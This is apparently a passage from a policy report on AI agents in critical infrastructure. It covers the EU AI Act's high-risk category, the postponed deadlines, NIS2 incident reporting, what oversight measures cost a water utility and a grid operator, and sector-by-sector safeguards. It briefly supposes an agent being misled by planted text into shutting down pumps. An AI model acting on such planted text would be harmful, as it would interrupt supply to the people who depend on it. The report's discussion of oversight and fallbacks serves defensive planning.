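The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In critical infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must manage risks, document the design, and build in logs and human oversight. Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee the systems.

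*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the category in July. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant solely for performance optimisation, efficiency or automation doesn't qualify.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) describes a further condition in the Commission's draft guidelines, that the government must have designated the organisation using the system as a "critical entity". The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a large city's water company and unregulated in the next town. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

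The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from the Commission.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | An AI pressure sensor in a monitoring system | None given |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasting demand, or warning operators of a likely outage |
| Gas | None given | Predicting pipeline maintenance, where separate safety systems remain |
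| Cloud data centres | Controlling fire alarms | Managing trouble tickets |

The electricity examples are hard to apply. The page also lists anomaly detection as not high-risk when a human operator checks the result, but this seems to be much the same system as the high-risk example. Forecasting grid imbalances is not high-risk either because its link to harm is indirect, even though, according to the page, an error could affect grid stability.

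Judging by these examples, the utility's scheduling agent is probably not high-risk, because its purpose is to save electricity. It would become high-risk at a designated utility if its provider sold it as a way to keep the tank from overflowing. The independent trip contains no AI, so the AI Act doesn't cover it. The Act gives utilities a reason to keep safety functions out of the agent, which is good engineering anyway. But it also places few requirements on the agent, even though a bad schedule could empty the tank.

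The definition also covers a component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", whatever its purpose. Although the draft guidelines emphasise direct protection, a court might find that the definition includes an agent that controls pumps. A utility that gives its agent control of physical equipment should therefore get legal advice before it relies on the narrower reading.

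### The postponed dates and the rules that apply now

The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, including critical infrastructure, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. William Fry places medical devices in that group. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by the same date. The European Union attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national authorities.

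Systems already in use before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald. This exemption is uncertain for agents because a supplier can replace a rented model without notice. A contract should require the supplier to announce such changes and state whether it considers them significant.

Some parts of the AI Act already apply. Providers and users must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus removed any need to guarantee a particular level. According to COBALT (2026), the transparency duties still apply from 2 August 2026. They generally require a utility's customer-service agent to be recognisable as AI to the people who talk to it.

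For now, the most useful rules come from NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which member states apply through their own laws. It covers energy, drinking water, health care, banking and digital infrastructure, although the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) takes precedence for most financial firms. Organisations must control access, plan for continuity and manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers. They must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

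NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, so it doesn't require an attacker. If the utility's agent shuts down the pumps and interrupts supply, the utility has to report it, regardless of who wrote the text that misled the agent. This avoids the problem with the US definition of a control incident. But NIS2 generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million, which leaves out many small water utilities.

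### What the protections cost

The protections take staff time every year. The following estimate for the water utility uses invented workloads and an hourly cost of about $77. That rate comes from FERC's estimate of paperwork under the CIP standards, which PolicyRisk's *Cyber Shields for Power Grid Get Routine Three-Year Extension* (2026) gives as 833,369 hours and $64.4 million a year for the whole industry.

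| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | Six a day, ten minutes each | 365 |
| Reading logs and refusals | 15 minutes a day | 91 |
| Practising manual operation | Six operators, 16 hours each | 96 |
| Testing after model updates | 12 updates, eight hours each | 96 |
| Stop and restore exercises | Four a year, three people, four hours each | 48 |
| Reviewing contracts and access | One week | 40 |
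| Total | | 736 |

That comes to about $57,000 a year, before the utility pays for the agent, log storage or a test system. If the utility runs a 200-kilowatt pump for nine hours a day and pays 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the pump's electricity costs about $79,000 a year. An agent that cut that bill by 10% would save about $7,900.

Setting limits once a night, instead of approving each action, would reduce the approval time to about 61 hours and the total cost to about $33,000, which is still four times the saving. The agent would have to save money elsewhere, perhaps by finding faults earlier, or the utility would have to share the testing with its neighbours. A fixed program that runs the pumps when power is cheap might achieve most of the saving without reading contractors' comments. ASD's ACSC similarly advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including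 dropping low-value processes.

The calculation looks much better for CAISO, where saving 28 analyst hours a day would be worth about $790,000 a year at the same rate. Much of the cost of testing, logging and exercises doesn't grow with the number of requests, so large operators have a considerable advantage.

But those 28 hours are the daily work of three or four people, and if CAISO cut their jobs, it would lose the staff who could review outages by hand when the agents fail. An operator that relies on manual review as its fallback therefore can't count all the saved hours as saved money. It could give the analysts other work and have them review outages by hand one day a month.

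Large organisations also tend to have better test systems and supplier contracts. PNNL has a control centre for experiments, but a small utility may have only its live pumps for testing. A bank can negotiate notice of model changes and an exit plan, whereas a town of 8,000 people usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. Shared test sites and model contracts from an industry association would help small organisations more than another list of recommended controls.

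The sectors differ most in how much harm delay causes. A ten-minute wait for approval costs the water utility almost nothing, because power prices rarely change that fast. The same wait would make most automated strategies on a trading desk useless, so a trading firm has to rely on automatic limits instead. During a grid emergency, waiting for approval could cause harm, so operators need procedures they have approved beforehand.

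Some claimed benefits come from simulations rather than real operations. RAND describes a simulation of a bitterly cold week in Europe in which AI control of heating and cooling in commercial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. Neither result involved language-model agents or included the cost of the protections described here.

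Delaying security work is also risky. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy argues in POWER that infrastructure operators need to install patches faster because AI can exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while operators take months to recover. He concedes that almost nobody has the budget to upgrade everything. Often, the same staff would have to test both the patches and the agent.

### The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks

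ASD's ACSC and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice would rule out most of the uses in this section. CAISO's agents only advise, but the list of planned outages they use is clearly sensitive because it shows when the grid is weakest. Patient records and payment instructions are also sensitive by nature.

Operators are planning to go further. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* quotes an expectation that the system will eventually have "hundreds of agents". The agencies also seem to expect agents to do riskier work, since their guidance recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and a gradual increase in autonomy.

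One way to reconcile the two is to judge a task's risk after counting the protections that the agent can't affect. Moving a set point by 10 cm is low-risk if an independent trip protects the tank, and high-risk if nothing does. This reading is more practical but easy to abuse, because an operator could call almost any task low-risk by assuming that its protections work. The worn valve and the misconfigured machines at Maiti's company show how that assumption can fail.

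The strict reading is better for actions that an operator can't undo. An agent should not disconnect a protective device, delete the only backup or send a large payment to a new payee, however strong the other protections appear. The looser reading seems reasonable when an agent only reads data or proposes actions, provided the data stay within approved systems and someone checks the proposals. The guidance partly supports this division, because it recommends that agents approved for low-risk tasks be unable to move into riskier ones by themselves.

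Assessing each task separately still misses failures that affect many operators at once, such as a faulty model update. Each utility could correctly classify its own pump scheduling as low-risk, but only a regulator, supplier or industry body can see the combined risk.

The electricity sector has begun trying to develop a common scale. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes SAFERai.power, an Electric Power Research Institute project with more than 25 founding members, including NERC and several grid operators. The project is intended to define levels of autonomy, tiers of use and the evidence that suppliers and utilities should provide for each. The published architectures do not specify how much evidence justifies a move to the next level, and SAFERai.power would fill that gap if it did so.

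Until then, each operator has to choose what to spend on first. The table lists the parts of the architecture that seem most valuable in each sector.

| Sector | Parts that matter most | Why | Fallback to practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A physics-based check outside the agent, and no route from the agent to grid controls | A planning error can go unnoticed for a day and then cause a blackout in minutes | Manual outage review |
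| Water | Fixed limits at the equipment, an independent trip and strong supplier contracts | Small utilities have few staff to watch an agent, but tanks give them hours to respond | Ordinary set points, then manual pumping |
| Health care | Narrow access to records, hidden credentials and a log of every change | Stolen data can't be recalled, and one wrong record can injure a patient | Paper charts and read-only copies |
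| Finance | Automatic limits on value, payee and rate, with an immediate stop | Losses can grow by millions of dollars a minute, too fast for human approval | Human traders and delayed payments |
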